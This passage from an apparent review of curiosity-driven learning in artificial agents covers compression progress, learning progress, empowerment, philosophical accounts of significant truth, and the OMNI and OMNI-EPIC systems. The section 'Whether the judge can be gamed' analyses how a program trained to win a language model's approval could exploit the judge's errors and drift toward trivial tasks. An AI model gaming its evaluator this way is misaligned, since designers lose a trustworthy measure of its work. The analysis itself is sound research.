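The arguments for the five properties partly support this objection. Ady and colleagues explain transience as a way to manage effort, because pursuing a question takes planning and movement, and dropping it frees the learner for other things. A program that can store its open questions and return to them later has less reason to forget them. They also argue that people can't learn everything, so it helps a society if its members specialise and share what they find. On the Japanese islet of Koshima, for example, one macaque began washing the sand off potatoes, and within years nearly the whole colony was doing it. Robots that share a memory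 could instead divide the work by a schedule, without each developing its own tastes.

Psychologists have long debated whether curiosity is unpleasant. The original grid-world agent imitated that unpleasantness with negative values everywhere except at the target. In one experiment, the researchers replaced these with positive values that were highest at the target. The agent behaved in much the same way and reached about as many targets, so it did not need the negative values, at least in that simple setting.

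Other properties make sense for reasons that have little to do with being human. Any agent with limited time in a large environment will learn more if it goes where an answer is likely to be and leaves once it has the answer. But a machine in a changing world may need to depart from the human pattern and recheck old answers.

Researchers sometimes want an agent to behave like a person. Kosoy and colleagues hope to use agents as models of how children think, and such a model should make children's mistakes as well as their discoveries. An agent that searched the maze perfectly would be a worse model of a four-year-old than one that sometimes retraced its steps.

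For a designer who wants a machine to find things out, people are more useful as a benchmark than as a pattern to copy. The Crafter players showed that someone with ordinary background knowledge can discover a great deal in 20 minutes, so the designer has reason to expect more from an agent that needs a hundred times as much experience. The comparison is about what the players discovered, which an agent could match with methods no person would use. A robot that found the gas leak by comparing ten thousand sensor readings would not have behaved like a curious person, but the people upstairs would have no reason to rate it lower for that.

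## Learnability and control as guides to what to learn

A robot that finds a gas leak by comparing ten thousand sensor readings first has to choose which readings to compare. Designers can grade its exploration afterwards by coverage, performance on later tasks or likeness to people, but they also need a rule to guide the robot while it explores. Two well-known rules are that the robot should learn what it can make progress on and that it should learn what it can affect. Because these rules refer only to the learner, designers can apply them without listing tasks or judging which subjects matter, even in a building that nobody has described to the robot.

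### Compression progress

In 1991, Schmidhuber rewarded an agent for improving its predictions. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, restates the idea in terms of compression. Data that follow a rule take up fewer bits once the agent knows the rule, so he treats a shorter description of the past as a better explanation of it. The agent works in four steps:

1. It stores everything it has observed and done.
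2. A compressor, such as a neural network that predicts some of the data from the rest, looks for ways to store the same history in fewer bits.
3. Whenever the compressor improves, the agent receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm chooses actions that it expects to lead to more savings.

If h is the history and C(p, h) is the number of bits that compressor p needs to store it, the reward is

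$$r^i = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

Both compressors have to work on the same history. Otherwise each new observation would change the total, even if the agent had learned nothing.

Suppose an agent watches a lamp that goes on and off in alternate seconds. A plain record of 1,000 seconds takes 1,000 bits. If the rule "on, off, repeat" takes 20 bits to write down, the agent earns a reward of 980 bits when it discovers the rule, and almost nothing for watching any longer. In a dark room, it finds the rule at once and has nothing more to gain. In front of a noisy screen, it never finds a rule, so 1,000 bits of noise still take 1,000 bits to record. The agent therefore gets no reward for watching noise or what it already knows. It also gets none for reading 1,000 random digits on a wall for the first time, whereas a reward based on information gain would give it about 3,300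 bits.

Schmidhuber's scientific example is gravity. Newton's short law greatly compresses records of falling objects, and Einstein's theory saved further bits by explaining cases that Newton's law got wrong. Schmidhuber applies the same idea to music. A listener makes no progress on a song heard ten times in a row, or on one so strange that they can't find any pattern in it. What counts as strange depends on the listener. People who have studied twelve-tone music, for example, tend to enjoy it more than people who haven't.

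He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future and solve the tasks it is given, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. This assumption is a reason to expect compression to be useful in general, but it doesn't help an agent choose between two subjects that compress equally well. Testing a compressor on an entire history also takes time, so the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it.

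### The playground experiment

Learning progress, the fall in prediction error, is easier to compute. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, built it into a robot that had to work out for itself which situations were of the same kind. Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. The robot begins with one region that contains every combination of sensor readings and actions. When a region has collected a set number of experiences, the algorithm divides it in two, choosing the split that makes the outcomes within each part most alike.
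2. Each region has its own predictor, trained only on that region's experiences, and its own list of past errors.
3. The algorithm averages about 25 recent errors in a region and compares the result with the same average 15 experiences earlier. The fall is the region's learning progress.
4. The robot considers a sample of possible actions, finds the region each belongs to, and takes the action whose region has shown the most progress. Some of the time it acts at random instead.

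The researchers first tried this on a simulated two-wheeled robot that made sounds near a toy and tried to predict its distance from the toy. Sounds in one frequency range made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero. Sounds in another range made the toy stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot set its wheels. In the remaining range, the toy moved at random. The robot made all kinds of sounds for about 250 steps, then concentrated on the ones that made the toy jump. Once it could predict those, it switched to the ones that made the toy stop. It seldom chose the sounds with random results.

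Across 100 runs, the robot learned to predict the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random, and slightly more accurately. The researchers measured accuracy only for the stationary toy because they knew it was the interesting part of the environment. The robot chose what to learn without their help, but they needed that knowledge to judge its choice.

The playground experiment put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite, hit or look at. The robot couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, swing a leg, and crouch to bite, and five numbers set the details of each movement. The robot spent its time first on situations that were easy to learn, then on harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing.

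In a version of the experiment that Oudeyer describes, a second robot imitated the learner's sounds. The learner usually began by moving its body in a disorganised way, then tried one kind of movement at a time. Next it directed its actions at objects, but often the wrong ones, making sounds at a toy elephant or trying to hit the other robot, which was out of reach. Finally it learned to bite the elephant, hit a hanging toy and make sounds at the robot that answered. Some runs reversed the stages, even though the robot started with the same settings. In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) use a similar experiment to suggest that children may discover communication through play.

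Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner argue that preset tasks would be a poor test of a robot meant to develop without tasks. They rely instead on the robot's internal records and on the stages of development an observer can see. These stages are good evidence that learning progress can lead a robot from easy activities to harder ones, but weaker evidence that it leads to valuable ones, because the researchers had put things worth playing with on the mat.

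### Knowledge or information

Schmidhuber's agent finds a screen of white noise boring because it contains no regularity that anyone could come to know. If curiosity were a drive for information, the agent should find the screen fascinating, since white noise is full of information in the technical sense that no shorter message could reproduce it. In *Knowledge and surprise*, the philosopher Nagel (2023) concludes that curiosity aims at knowledge, which, unlike belief, is *factive*, meaning that people can only know what is true. On this view, an agent that becomes more certain of a wrong map has not achieved the aim of curiosity, even though its beliefs have changed.

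Nagel also proposes a reason why animals need curiosity. They learn by correcting their predictions, so they gain knowledge when something surprises them. Curiosity leads them towards surprises, and learning removes the surprise. An agent can gain knowledge without curiosity. The chess program AlphaZero did so when it was rewarded only for winning. But a chess player can see the whole board, and a game lasts about 40 moves a side. An animal sees only part of its surroundings and may wait a long time for food, so it benefits from the earlier reward that curiosity provides.

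The argument is convincing as a case against making raw information the aim of curiosity, but less convincing as a case for using surprise as the means. Nagel expects an agent rewarded for surprise to give up small surprises, such as coin tosses, for larger ones later. But as the earlier coin example showed, small rewards that never stop can add up to more than the reward for a large discovery, so a reward for progress serves Nagel's aim better.

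It also doesn't follow that all knowledge is equally worth having. Someone who memorises the digits on a wall knows them in Nagel's sense. People will even accept pain to answer trivial questions. In one experiment that Nagel describes, green pens were harmless, red pens always gave a mild electric shock, and yellow pens might do either. People left alone with the pens clicked the yellow ones more than the red and green ones combined.

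### Many predictions at once

A robot usually has many things to predict and can attend to only a few, so it has to divide its time. Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, studied this choice in the second bandit described earlier, where the agent estimates several numbers and can't observe its true error, so it has to use an intrinsic reward as a substitute.

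The researchers tried 14 such rewards in more than 50,000 configurations, running each configuration 200 times. They left four of the rewards out of the main results because they performed poorly. The simplest problem has two noisy targets, one constant and one drifting, and the agent should end up spending most of its time on the drifting one.

Much depended on the part of the agent that makes the predictions. After each reading, a predictor moves its estimate w by a fraction α of its error δ. One of the simplest rewards, Weight Change, is the size of that movement:

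$$r^i = |w_{t+1} - w_t| = \alpha\,|\delta|$$

If α is fixed at 0.1, an agent that keeps reading a noisy target moves its estimate by about 0.08 each time, indefinitely. On the drifting target the estimate moves by only about 0.06, so the noisy target gives more reward. The researchers therefore tried Autostep, an algorithm that adjusts α separately for each target. It raises α when successive errors have the same sign, because the estimate is lagging behind, and lowers α when the sign keeps changing, because the estimate is jumping around a fixed average. With α at 0.001 for a noisy target and 0.5 for the drifting one, the movements become about 0.0008 and 0.15, so the same reward is now higher for the drifting target, where the agent still has something to learn.

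With Autostep, errors fell to about half their previous level. These are the average errors for five of the rewards:

| Intrinsic reward | What earns it | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Weight Change | A large change in the estimate | 0.108 |
| Unexpected Demon Error | An average error that is large for its usual spread | 0.109 |
| Uncertainty Change | A change in how much the estimate varies | 0.110 |
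| Error Derivative | A change in average error over a recent stretch | 0.124 |
| Squared Error | A large error in either direction | 0.292 |

Error Derivative, a form of Oudeyer's learning progress, did rather badly. With fixed learning rates, only one of 12 settings led to sensible choices. With Autostep, none did, and the agent chose all four actions about equally often. A good predictor corrects each error that the drift creates, so its average error hardly changes, and the formula doesn't count this continual learning as progress.

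A harder problem had eight targets, one of which made sudden jumps. Weight Change again gave the lowest error. An agent rewarded for information gain chose the jumping target almost all the time and did worse than one that chose at random. But this reward only approximated information gain and relied on the false assumption that the targets followed a bell curve, so the result is weak evidence about exact information gain.

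Linke and colleagues conclude that designers should improve their learners and keep the rewards simple. Their evidence is strong for this small environment, but they don't know how well this approach will work in larger ones. The researchers also decided for the agent what was worth knowing, since they chose the prediction targets and gave each the same weight in the score.

### Predicting one's own progress

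An agent that takes its goals from ordinary language may have millions of them, too many to retest regularly. It could update its record of a goal only when it practises that goal, but then it would miss the effect of practice on similar goals. Experts can sort the goals into groups if they know the environment well enough.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, have a language model learn to predict its own success instead. The model reads a goal g and estimates C(g), its chance of achieving it. After each attempt, training moves the estimate towards the actual result, which also changes the estimates for goals with similar meanings. The agent keeps earlier versions of this predictor and compares them with the current one:

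$$\text{progress}(g) = |C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g)|$$

The agent then practises goals in proportion to this number, apart from some random choices. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, the agent also returns to goals it is starting to forget.

Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text game about picking up objects, growing plants and using them to raise animals. They trained a small language model with 248 million parameters for 500,000 episodes on 25,000 goals. Eighty per cent of the goals were impossible, such as growing a lion when there was no water for the plants. Another 16 per cent were to pick something up, 3.2 per cent to grow plants, 0.7 per cent to raise herbivores and 0.1 per cent to raise carnivores. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90 per cent success in every category, though a method with expert groups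 got there faster.

The researchers also checked how well each method predicted success on goals the agent had never practised. The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual success, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Type of goal | MAGELLAN | Expert groups | Records of practised goals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
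| Raise a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Raise a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.53 |

The perfect score for carnivores is misleading because the agent that kept records only of practised goals predicted that it would fail at any new goal, and it never learned to raise carnivores.

These results show that learning progress is practical for far more goals than a robot could test one by one, at least in a small text world. But they depend on how the researchers measured success. The researchers averaged over the four categories, so carnivores made up a quarter of the score. If every possible goal had counted equally, an agent that could only pick things up would have scored 80 per cent, and carnivores would have contributed half of one per cent.

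### Endless trivia

Suppose a machine in a building's lobby displays a new number pattern every hour, each with its own rule. A robot saves 10 bits an hour by working out the rules. It could instead study the building's heating system, which would save 8 bits an hour for ten hours. A robot that goes wherever progress is fastest will stay in the lobby forever. The patterns aren't noise, the robot doesn't already know them, and everything it learns about them is true.

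Schmidhuber could reply that the robot will eventually discover how the machine makes its rules. Each new pattern would then take very few extra bits to describe, and the robot would get bored. This reply holds if the rules have enough in common. Otherwise, the robot keeps making real progress on something nobody needs to know.

The drifting target in the experiments by Linke and colleagues raises a similar problem. Its value changes at random, so an estimate soon goes out of date and the agent has to keep returning. The researchers counted this as correct behaviour because the target was part of the score. The best agents would have returned just as often if the target had been the position of a dead leaf on a pond.

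### Subjects that are slow to start

Learning progress can also lead an agent to give up too early. Suppose a robot can study 20 subjects and chooses at random a tenth of the time. One subject takes 200 lessons before the robot's errors begin to fall. Until then the subject shows no progress, so the robot picks it only by chance, about once every 200 steps. The 200 lessons will therefore take about 40,000 steps, and more will be needed if the robot forgets between lessons.

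The simulated robot with the toy had a mild version of this problem. While it practised the easy sounds, its error for the harder ones rose before it fell. Random actions gave it enough experience of the harder sounds to discover that it could learn them. In Little-Zoo, Gaven and colleagues examined an agent that had mastered picking things up and growing plants but was making no progress on anything else, so all the methods had to search without guidance. Choosing at random among goals finds a carnivore once in a thousand tries, while choosing at random among the five expert groups finds one once in five. Methods using the expert groups did discover new areas of progress sooner, because the experts had put all the impossible goals together.

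Schmidhuber's theory allows for patience in principle, since the agent should maximise all expected future progress, not just its recent progress. But no computable method can do this perfectly, and in practice agents usually judge the future by the recent past. His own agent is supposed to lose interest in whatever has resisted compression and seems likely to keep resisting it. A short program can produce all the digits of π, but they look random to a simple statistical learner, which can never do better than guessing. A learner with no reason to suspect such a program would move on. Schmidhuber himself found the simple geometry behind two of his drawings only after hundreds of frustrating failures.

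Groundwork is less of an obstacle when each stage brings its own progress, as when the humanoid robot learned to move its hand, then the joystick, then the ball. A teacher can also supply the missing steps or assure the student that the subject is worth learning, but then the teacher's judgement, rather than the student's own progress, keeps the student going.

### Control as a filter

A robot's camera records many things that have nothing to do with the robot, such as clouds and passing traffic. If the robot attends only to what its actions can change, it has much less to learn. The idea also has support in psychology, where theories reviewed by Oudeyer and colleagues (2016) hold that people are motivated by how much control they have over objects, other people and themselves.

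Inverse-dynamics features are one way to build such a filter. A neural network receives two successive observations and predicts which action the agent took between them. To do this well, it must represent what changes with the agent's actions, but it can ignore the rest. If a robot turns left, the furniture shifts to the right in its view, so the network learns to represent the furniture's position. The clouds also move, but their movement doesn't help predict which way the robot turned. The agent's curiosity reward comes from errors in predicting these features, so it gets no reward for an odd-looking cloud.

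The filter can miss even things the robot controls. Suppose the robot opens a tap and the room floods an hour later. The rising water doesn't help infer the robot's latest action, so the network isn't trained to represent it. The filter can also let randomness through, as it did when an action switched the noisy TV to a random channel.

Empowerment deals with that television better. If a remote control has 32 numbered buttons that work, the robot can choose among 32 outcomes, which gives it 5 bits of empowerment. If the remote has only one button, which picks a channel at random, the picture can reveal at most whether the robot pressed it, so the robot has at most 1 bit of empowerment, however many channels there are.

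Empowerment can also favor trivial abilities. A robot that can set ten light switches in any pattern can choose among 1,024 outcomes, which gives it 10 bits of empowerment, while a lever that opens the only door gives it 1 bit. Measuring empowerment over longer plans may correct this, because the robot can do much more once it is through the door. It won't help if those additional options are also trivial, such as setting more light switches.

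Control and learnability are also separate. Linke and colleagues left empowerment out of their comparison partly because it doesn't take the agent's learning progress into account. A designer can combine the two by rewarding progress at achieving goals instead of progress at prediction. The humanoid robot in Oudeyer's review worked this way. It wasn't told which of the objects around it were beyond its control, and these included another robot that moved about. Practice at controlling the other robot would bring no improvement, so a reward for progress would steer it towards the joystick, where it could improve. MAGELLAN also measures progress at goals, so impossible ones eventually drop out.

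### Weather and astronomy

Weather is a harder case for control, because people can learn about it and use what they learn, but can't change it. Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a town where it rains on half of all days. Covering a parcel costs 1, and leaving it uncovered in the rain costs 10. Without a forecast, the robot should cover every parcel, at a cost of 1 a day. With a perfect forecast it covers parcels only on wet days, for an average cost of 0.5. In general, if u(a, x) is how well action a turns out when the world is in condition x, knowing x in advance is worth

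$$V = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a u(a,x)\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_x\big[u(a,x)\big]$$

Here V is 0.5 a day. The formula applies even if the robot has no influence over x. A filter that removes whatever the robot can't affect would remove the rain, and therefore the forecast.

Learning progress does better here because weather follows patterns that a robot can partly learn. Schmidhuber gives the example of the sunrise, which happens every day, so an agent saves many bits by storing the regularity once.

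Inverse-dynamics features have the same weakness in astronomy. When an astronomer turns a telescope, the stars shift across the image, so a network trained to guess the telescope's movements would represent where the stars appear. Training would do little to make it represent a planet's slow movement against the stars, because that happens whichever way the telescope turns. Yet records of such movements helped people discover the law of gravity.

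Astronomy increases control once people can use it to navigate. A sailor who can navigate by the stars can choose among eight harbours and reliably reach any of them, which is 3 bits of empowerment, while one who can't may have no reliable choice. This is a good reason to value astronomy at that point, but it would not have given anyone a reason to start watching the sky, because they would have had to know what the stars were useful for before studying them.

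Using learnability and control as guides also leaves out subjects that may never increase anyone's control. One of Oudeyer's examples of human exploration is a scientist who turns a telescope towards distant galaxies. A scientist guided by control should point the telescope at something closer, and one guided by progress should keep studying galaxies only until another subject becomes easier to make progress on.

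## Human interest and significance as guides to what to learn

An astronomer can justify studying distant galaxies by saying that they are interesting and that people would like to know what is out there. This reason does not depend on progress or control. The same people would see little value in a robot working out a new number pattern in the lobby every hour. To build this preference into a machine, a designer needs a standard from outside the learner. Philosophers disagree about where such a standard comes from, and some engineers have tried to get one from language models.

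### The problem of trivial truths

Hardly anyone would call counting the blades of grass on a lawn a good inquiry, yet it reliably produces new truths, so it should count as a success if inquiry aims at knowledge. In *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, Grimm (2008) imagines turning down an invitation to spend an evening memorising the phone book for Topeka, Kansas, and asks whether he has really missed anything.

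Many philosophers conclude that inquiry aims at significant truth, not just truth. Treanor (2012) presents their argument in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* before arguing against it. Suppose an inquirer can open only one of two doors. She would learn the distance between two grains of sand from one, and from the other that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. She will choose the door about stars. On this argument, she must care about something besides truth, since both statements are true.

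Trivial truths still have some value. Whitcomb (2018), in *Some Epistemic Roles for Curiosity*, argues that a true belief about the number of grains of sand on earth is better than a false one, even for someone who has never wondered about it. But an agent with a limited number of steps has to rank truths, and counting how many it learns gives it no reason to prefer truths about the stars to truths about sand.

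### Significance from human questions

In *Unacceptable Images* and later chapters of *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher writes that science aims "not to discover any old truth but to discover significant truths". He thinks significance always depends on people's interests and projects. Even physicists who look for the ultimate constituents of matter, with no practical use in mind, assume that this question deserves money and talent more than others do. US politicians made such a judgement when they funded the mapping of the human genome but refused to fund a giant particle accelerator.

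A question can also inherit significance from another question. Kitcher represents this with a *significance graph*, in which an arrow from one question to another means that the second matters because of the first. *Regarding scientific significance* (Magnus, 2008) gives the example of syphilis. Before researchers found the bacterium that causes the disease, they studied how cases varied with climate and season, because the pattern might hint at the cause and so at a treatment. Once they found the bacterium, the question lost its significance because they no longer needed the hint, although its answer was still true.

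We can draw a small graph for the robot in the building. If people want parcels on the third floor, it matters where the stairs are, and therefore which lever opens the door to them. The 1,000 digits on the wall have no arrow leading to them. If someone discovers that the digits include the code for the lift, we add an arrow and the digits become significant.

Some of the first arrows start from practical needs, such as health, and others from what Kitcher calls natural curiosity, which makes people ask how living things grow or what the past was like. Magnus mentions a child who looks up at a Tyrannosaurus skeleton and wants to know about dinosaurs for no further purpose.

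A simpler definition would drop the graph and count a truth as significant if it answers a question someone is curious about. Whitcomb objects that people usually stop being curious once they know the answer, so hardly anything people know would be significant. Asking what people would be curious about if they knew all the facts doesn't help, because they would have no questions left. Whitcomb finds Kitcher's combination of curiosity and relevance more promising, but adds that it still needs an account of what makes one truth relevant to another. Kitcher's broad questions may also avoid the problem of curiosity ending, since nobody finishes learning, for example, how living things grow.

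Magnus worries mainly that natural curiosity is too unsteady for the role Kitcher gives it. Students' curiosity can depend on whether a class comes before or after lunch, or whether the room has windows. This matters because Kitcher also proposes that research priorities should ideally reflect how citizens would vote after learning about one another's concerns and hearing from experts which projects would address them. If the order in which the citizens hear things changes what they are curious about, there may be no single way they would vote.

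Voters can also overlook work whose importance nobody can yet see. Gregor Mendel's experiments on heredity in peas received no recognition until years after his death, and Magnus thinks Kitcher's ideal citizens would not have chosen them in the nineteenth century. The citizens could set aside money for projects that seem unlikely to succeed, but they still wouldn't know which ones to support.

A significance graph handles the gas leak in the basement better than a list of tasks does. People who want to stay alive have a reason to care about gas even if they don't mention it, and any expert could draw the arrow from survival to the leak. But hardly anyone in Mendel's time could have drawn the arrow from heredity to his peas, so a graph made then would probably have missed their significance.

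### Whether trivial truths contain less truth

Treanor thinks the choice between the two doors is an unfair test. Suppose the doors hid "Affan has a daughter" and "Affan has a daughter and a son". An inquirer would prefer the second, but only because it contains more truth. The sentence about stars may also contain much more truth than the one about sand, even though neither contains the word "and". Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by counting swigs, which vary in size. If the sentence about stars does contain more truth, an inquirer who chooses it may want nothing but truth, and human interests need not explain the choice.

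This shows a gap in the usual argument, but it doesn't show that trivial truths contain less truth. To show that, Treanor would need a way to measure truth, and the paper doesn't offer one. Magnus, writing earlier, doubted that anyone could count truths, because most inquiries could lead to infinitely many. Comparing how much truth two people know is easy when one knows everything the other knows and something more, as with Affan's children, but much harder when one knows about stars and the other about sand.

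Engineers' measures of information don't settle the matter. The digits on the wall still contain far more bits than the fact about the lever, though Treanor could fairly reply that bits measure the length of a message, not the amount of truth in it. Compression is closer to the measure the argument needs. A law about how stars form shortens the records of a great many stars, while the distance between two grains of sand shortens almost nothing. But the number patterns in the lobby can be compressed too, so an agent seeking as much truth as possible by this measure might still spend its life there.

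### Curiosity and pleasure

Brady (2018), in *Curiosity and Pleasure*, doubts that the things people are curious about have anything valuable in common. He draws on the psychologist Paul Silvia, who holds that people find something interesting when they judge it new or puzzling and think they can understand it. In the experiments Brady describes, people rated complex shapes the most interesting and simple ones the most enjoyable. Art experts were more interested in complex pictures than novices were, presumably because the experts expected to understand them.

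Neither judgement is about importance. Experiments also suggest that making a boring task more important doesn't necessarily make it more interesting. If land reform in twelfth-century Wales fascinates one person and bores another, Brady sees no reason to call either irrational.

He nevertheless thinks that curiosity is valuable in itself, and compares it to pleasure. On the theory of pleasure he favours, a warm bath is pleasant because the bather likes the sensation. The sensation has no special value of its own, but the state of having and liking it does. Similarly, it can be good to be curious about a question even if nothing about the answer makes it worth knowing.

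Brady's account may explain why people admire curiosity, but it is of little help to a designer. If being curious is what matters, a robot that studies number patterns in the lobby does as well as one that studies the heating. It is also unclear whether the account applies to robots, because Brady is describing an emotion that people feel, and a number that a program computes may not have the same kind of value.

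Brady says that curiosity tends to benefit people, because new things add to what they know and things they can understand don't take too much effort to learn. But he calls this connection only more or less reliable, and a designer can't assume it holds for a machine in surroundings very different from the ones human curiosity developed in. Silvia's two conditions are also close to learnability, so a machine that followed them would have the same trouble with endless learnable trivia.

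### A language model as a judge of interest

People can often recognise an interesting question without being able to define one. *OMNI* ("Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness"; Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) tries to give a machine this ability by using language models, which learn from vast amounts of text in which people describe what interests and bores them. Its example of a learnable but uninteresting activity is endlessly rearranging silverware.

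In OMNI, a reinforcement learning agent receives one task at a time and a reward for completing it. The language model doesn't act in the environment. It only helps to choose the tasks, as follows:

1. The program regularly tests the agent on every task and estimates its learning progress from the gap between two running averages of its success rate, one of which responds to changes more slowly. As in MAGELLAN, tasks on which the agent is getting worse also count.
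2. The language model receives a description of the environment, a list of tasks the agent already does well and some examples of how to choose interesting tasks. Its instructions say that the agent wants to learn "as many interestingly different skills as possible". It then decides which of the other tasks are interesting.
3. The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.
4. It picks the next tasks at random, in proportion to their weights.

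If L is the learning progress on a task and m is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one, the probability of choosing task i is

$$P(i) = \frac{m_i L_i}{\sum_j m_j L_j}$$

Suppose 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all show the same progress. The filter raises the share of practice the agent spends on the interesting tasks from 14 per cent to 99.4 per cent.

The researchers tested this in Crafter, the survival game from the earlier comparisons, after removing the need to survive. They treated 15 of the original tasks, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe, as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks, such as collecting two pieces of wood or collecting three, and 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed. GPT-3 was the judge in Crafter, and GPT-4 was the judge in BabyAI, a grid world in which agents follow up to five instructions in a row.

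A third experiment used a simulated kitchen with an unlimited number of possible tasks. GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote the conditions for checking whether the agent had completed them. When told that an agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't yet pick up the apple or open the fridge, it suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine.

The researchers compared OMNI with choosing tasks at random and with using learning progress alone. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time in the first two environments, or more than 60 per cent of the time in the kitchen. These are the medians of ten runs:

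| Result | Random tasks | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter: interesting tasks learned (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter: interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter: average success on interesting tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |
| BabyAI: tasks learned (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen: tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

Random choice is a weak baseline in Crafter, where 91 per cent of the tasks were impossible, so the comparison with learning progress is more informative. OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring tasks, even though it hardly ever practised the ones the model had rejected. Presumably an agent that can make a stone pickaxe has also become good at collecting several pieces of wood.

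The kitchen result is harder to interpret. The learning-progress agent received randomly generated tasks with up to ten stages, and most of these tasks were too difficult. GPT-4's tasks were easier and more sensible, so we can't tell how much of OMNI's advantage came from selecting interesting tasks.

In Crafter and BabyAI, Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model with an "oracle", a judge they designed to identify the interesting tasks correctly. OMNI did almost as well with the language model as with the oracle. It also beat learning progress when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones or the same tasks in different words ("gather wood" for "collect wood").

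These results show that a language model can recognise repetition, which is useful because an agent guided by progress alone gets stuck on repetitive tasks. They are weaker evidence that it can recognise significance. The researchers decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and most people would agree that collecting seven pieces of wood is much like collecting six. The philosophers' cases, such as measuring the distance between two grains of sand, are harder because they don't repeat anything the inquirer has already done.

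### Writing new worlds

OMNI could choose only among tasks in worlds that people had already built. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed much of this restriction by having language models write the worlds too. (EPIC stands for "Environments Programmed in Code".) Their system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed to learn, and adds to it in a cycle:

1. The program picks a task from the archive at random and finds the tasks most similar to it. A language model reads these and proposes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting.
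2. A language model writes code for the world, the reward and the conditions that end an attempt. If the code fails to compile, the model gets up to five chances to correct it.
3. A second check compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different.
4. An agent trains on the task, and a success detector decides whether it has learned it. The program then adds the task to the archive as a success or, after a limited number of further attempts, as a failure.

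The same world can support very different tasks. In a world with a ball and a moving target, one reward could encourage a robot to hit the target and another could penalise it for touching the target.

Faldor and colleagues added the second check partly because the model that proposes tasks receives only a small part of the archive. They compare this process to a researcher getting an idea from a few papers, then searching the literature to check whether it is new. They also note that judging a solution is often easier for models than producing one.

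In principle, OMNI-EPIC could produce any task that a computer can simulate, although the researchers limited it to one physics simulator and demonstrated it on a simple wheeled robot. It also depends much more on the language model's judgement than the Crafter experiment did. People supplied a fixed set of tasks for Crafter and could check the agent against them, whereas OMNI-EPIC's own models determine what there is to learn, apart from a few starting examples.

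### Whether the judge can be gamed

Zhang and colleagues chose a language model because they think any fixed formula for interestingness will fail once a program tries to maximise it. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a program rewarded for novelty may produce endless solutions that differ only superficially. The noisy TV is a similar case.

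A language model is harder to exploit than a simple formula, because it can recognize that two differently worded tasks are the same. But Zhang and colleagues expect it to eventually fail in the same way. They warn that if someone trained a program to propose tasks the model rates as interesting, the ratings might stop being a good measure of what is interesting.

Suppose a program proposes 900 trivial tasks and 100 good ones. The judge approves 80 per cent of the good tasks and mistakenly approves 5 per cent of the trivial ones. It then approves 80 good tasks and 45 trivial ones, so 36 per cent of the approved tasks are trivial. If the designer trains the program to win approval, it will learn to produce more of whatever the judge approves, including the kind of trivial task the judge mistakenly approves. If that kind is easier to invent than a good task, the program could end up proposing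 only trivial tasks that the judge approves.

The OMNI experiments put little pressure on the language model's judgment, because the agent was rewarded for completing tasks, not for getting high ratings from the model. The good results therefore don't show that the model's judgments would stay reliable if an agent were trained to get high ratings. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are also old models. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes, but a program trained against it could still find those that remain.

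Zhang and colleagues suggest having people regularly rate the model's choices and retraining it on those ratings. This should correct many errors, but if Brady is right that interest and importance often diverge, a model that perfectly predicted what people find interesting would still miss some things they need to know. It might also miss things that most people of its time overlook. For example, a language model trained only on texts from the middle of the nineteenth century would probably have rated Mendel's experiments on peas as uninteresting.

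A stricter test than the one in Crafter would have people and language models rate the same unfamiliar tasks, without examples from the researchers, and then check which tasks turned out to be useful. This would measure a model's agreement with people separately from its ability to pick out what is worth learning.

### Searching without an objective

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who both worked on OMNI, are also known for arguing that choosing an objective in advance can prevent people from reaching it. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they studied programs that imitate evolution. Such a program creates many controllers for a robot, keeps the best ones, makes altered copies of them and repeats the process. The best controllers are usually those closest to the objective, but selecting them can mislead the search.

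Suppose a maze has a dead end one metre from the exit, with a wall in between, and the route to the exit first leads ten metres away. A controller that drives into the dead end scores better than one that starts along the right route. The program therefore keeps the wrong controller, and small changes to it will not get the robot past the wall.

Lehman and Stanley's *novelty search* ignores the exit and keeps controllers whose behaviour differs from what earlier controllers have done. *NOVELEAT*, a paper about combining novelty search with objectives, gives the usual measure. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours so far, μ₁ to μ_k:

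$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \operatorname{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

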